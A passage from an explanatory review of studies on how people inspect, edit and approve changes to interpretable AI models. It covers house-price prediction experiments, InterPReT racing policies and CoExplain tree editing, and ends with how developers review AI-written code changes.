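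People who saw the two-input model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its weights followed that one, although following the two-input model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment was chosen to make the model predict badly. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms alone raised its prediction by $700,000. Participants who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than those who could not. The same happened in a second experiment with prices reduced to typical American levels. The effects were fairly small, as the test statistics imply differences of roughly 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations.

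The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the model's weights had overloaded people with information, so that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. Looking at the apartment alone first would prevent this. But there is another possible explanation. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction just before estimating the price themselves, and accurately guessing a prediction that was too high could have raised their own estimates.

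The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and showed some participants a warning that the apartment was unusual. Participants who saw the weights again corrected the model less, by about 0.35 standard deviations, when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. This supports the overload explanation and suggests that a warning is a simple remedy, if a program can recognise unusual cases.

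The participants were not experts, received a flat fee and could not change the model. They were judging one apartment at a time, not searching the model for faults. The researchers did search it, and they used the large weight they noticed on bathrooms to design the trap. They say that this would have been harder with an opaque model. The physicians who edited GAMs and the volunteers who removed misleading concepts from image classifiers were also examining the models themselves. The results are therefore compatible, since readable weights can help someone who is looking for a fault but may distract someone who is using the model to make a decision.

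### Teaching a racing policy

With InterPReT, people adjust a policy by giving instructions and demonstrations. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) tested it with 34 people, most of whom had little or no experience developing AI. The participants taught a program to drive a simulated racing car. Half used InterPReT, and the other half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network.

A language model turns instructions such as "Desired speed is 70" into a short program that computes named quantities. In one such program, the steering command was

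$$\text{steer} = w_x\,\bar{x} + w_\theta\,\bar{\theta} + w_h\,h$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{\theta}$ are the average sideways position and angle of the road ahead and $h$ is the car's current heading. The instructions determine which quantities appear in the program and how they combine. The weights still come from training, which adjusts them until the program's actions match the person's driving. A new instruction therefore leads to a new program and another short training run. It also can't push the car beyond what the demonstrations contain. If someone says "go fast" but drives slowly, the program learns that slow driving is fast.

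Both groups ended with policies that drove about equally well on the training track, at average speeds of 51.5 and 49.6. The InterPReT group needed 44% less demonstration data, and its policies were more robust:

| Test | Advantage of InterPReT in average speed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unfamiliar tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |
| Unusual starting positions | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
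| Random disturbances to the controls | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |

The participants' own instructions seem to have mattered. Performance was worse when Zhu and colleagues reused the same demonstrations with a program that the language model had written without any instructions, and also when the instructions only selected the inputs for an ordinary network. But the participants had given those demonstrations while watching how InterPReT responded, which may have favoured InterPReT.

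InterPReT also describes each policy in words, and some participants used these descriptions to make precise changes. One description mentioned a variable called "border" that marks sharp corners. A participant then told the system to accelerate to full speed wherever border was below 0.4, and the next program contained exactly that condition. The descriptions did not help people judge how robust their policies were. The two groups gave similar ratings when asked how well their policies would drive on other tracks.

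The experimenters did not ask participants to repair a policy that had stopped working after a task change. The study therefore supports the claim that such policies break less often, but provides less evidence about whether people can fix them.

### Editing the explanation of a network

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a repair. Its system, CoExplain, shows users a small decision tree that imitates a neural network. When a user edits the tree, a program converts the new tree back into a network, so the edit changes the decisions as well as the explanation.

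In the conversion, a question such as "is $x$ at least $\tau$?" becomes a unit whose output is close to 1 for a clear yes and close to 0 for a clear no. Two answers $p$ and $q$ on the same branch combine as

$$\max(0,\;p + q - 1)$$

which equals 1 only if both answers are 1. Because the result is a network, ordinary training can then improve it. CoExplain can adjust only the thresholds, such as $\tau$, or reorganise the whole tree. Users can accept all of its suggestions or only some of them.

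The study had 43 participants, most of whom had no expert knowledge of the tasks, which were to predict people's incomes, house prices and heart disease. For each task, the researchers split the data into two parts with different patterns and trained the network on one. Participants then received a written rule based on the other part, which stood for the new situation. One group could only read the network's tree, one could edit it by hand, and one could edit it with CoExplain's suggestions. The first three rows show how often participants correctly predicted the network's decision while looking at the tree.

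| Measure | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted decision, income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Predicted decision, house price | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Predicted decision, heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Network's accuracy on the original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Network's accuracy on the new data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

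The gains in prediction were large, between 0.87 and 2.01 standard deviations. The trees matched the networks' decisions about 97% of the time on average, so anyone who followed the branches correctly would have predicted almost every decision. But participants who could only read the tree scored low. For house prices, they got 38% wrong, about as many as without it.

People who edited may have done better simply because the network now followed their own rules. "I know the rule well because I created it," one participant said. That familiarity is useful to an owner maintaining a system, but it doesn't show that the participants had found a fault in the original network, because they already knew from the written rule what the new situation required.

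Editing by hand raised average accuracy on the new data by 22 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy on the original data by 19. CoExplain's suggestions reduced that loss to 9 points. The gains on the new data are less certain than the losses, because the three groups' accuracy on the new data did not differ overall by a statistically significant amount.

Chen and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning would need 148 labeled heart-disease cases to match the edited networks, and that a person could label them in about 16 minutes. However, the labels in their simulation came from the same written rule that the participants had received. Anyone who already has such a rule could have a program label every case in moments. Editing saves more time when experts haven't written down what they know and find it easier to write a rule than to label cases.

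### What limits adjustment by hand

A model's size limits how well people can check it. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and Caruana and colleagues would have shown doctors all of them. Their model of hospital readmissions had 4,456, too many for experts to examine carefully, so the researchers showed the six terms that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. This can explain a single prediction, but people could miss a harmful term that rarely ranks among the largest. Chen and colleagues limited their trees to four levels and 16 end points to keep them manageable. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong was about 25 times that size.

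People also need named inputs. Doctors could question the asthma term because they know what asthma is. The participants who taught the racing policy saw a picture of the track, but the policy received speeds, angles and positions as numbers. Zhu and colleagues say a real robot would need a vision system to supply those numbers. Chen and colleagues demonstrate a similar approach with heart recordings, in which software first measures named intervals and the tree uses the measurements. As with concept bottlenecks, editing the tree can't correct a wrong measurement.

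When inputs are correlated, a local edit can be misleading even if every input has a name. Many patients with asthma also wheeze, and the pneumonia model has a separate input for wheezing. Training might assign part of the benefit of intensive care to each input. Someone who deletes only the asthma term would then leave part of the fault in place.

Removing asthma from the inputs and training again could be worse. In a simple weighted sum with only these two inputs, fitted by least squares, the weight on wheezing would change from $b_w$ to

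$$b_w' = b_w + b_a\,(s_1 - s_0)$$

where $b_a$ is the old weight on asthma, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the shares of patients with asthma among those who wheeze and those who do not. With invented values of −0.5 for $b_a$, 60% for $s_1$ and 10% for $s_0$, the weight on wheezing falls by 0.25. Wheezing then stands in for asthma, and the fault is harder to see. It is safer to keep the asthma input during training, so that its term can absorb the pattern, and delete the term afterwards.

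Finally, the editor may be wrong. The physicians flattened the drop in risk after age 100 because they feared that very old patients would miss out on care. Caruana and colleagues also thought the drop was probably an artefact of having few such patients, but they mention that people who live that long may be unusually resilient. When Chen and colleagues watched 14 people write rules before the main study, most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. One data scientist who tried GAM Changer worried that people could "just add whatever relationship they want". An undo button and a record of edits help only if someone notices the error.

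### Approving a machine's change

Language models increasingly write the changes, as in the one-round revisions of game-playing programs, which no person checked. If a person does check, their job becomes deciding whether to approve a change after the model has diagnosed the fault and written the fix.

Participants in the CoExplain study accepted about 90% of the suggested edits. This may have been right, because the suggestions improved accuracy. But the study did not include bad suggestions to test whether people would reject them. After the system repeatedly dropped the age of the house as a factor, one participant gave up a belief about house prices because they thought it might be better to follow the AI.

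Ordinary software development provides more evidence. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Telling them that an AI had written a revision had no clear effect on their decisions, but making the code more complex led them to accept more incorrect revisions. This is a reason to favor small edits to a readable policy over a new program, since a reviewer can understand one changed threshold more easily.

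Developers say they are more careful with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving it. When still uncertain about a change, 44% said they would block it if an AI had written it, compared with 19% if a person had. These are self-reports, however, and Singh's experiment found no such difference in behaviour.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 code changes that AI agents had proposed on GitHub, a site where developers share code. No review was recorded for 61% of them, and people took part in reviewing only 16%, though some developers may have read a change without leaving a comment. This doesn't necessarily mean that people neglect AI-written code, because in projects that also had human-written changes, people took part in reviewing about 30%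 of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human-written changes.

When people review AI-written code, they seem to spend more effort on it than on human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports 11.8% more rounds of discussion. It also finds that the suggestions developers adopt from AI reviewers add more length and complexity to code than the suggestions they adopt from people. Repeated changes of this kind would gradually make a readable policy harder to check.

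An owner could have a second AI system review the change. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before accepting a change, and 64.2% of those that human reviewers had missed and people discovered only afterwards. But AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that require reasoning about distant parts of the code. People are also more likely to approve a mistake when a revision is complicated, so a second AI reviewer can't replace testing the revised policy.
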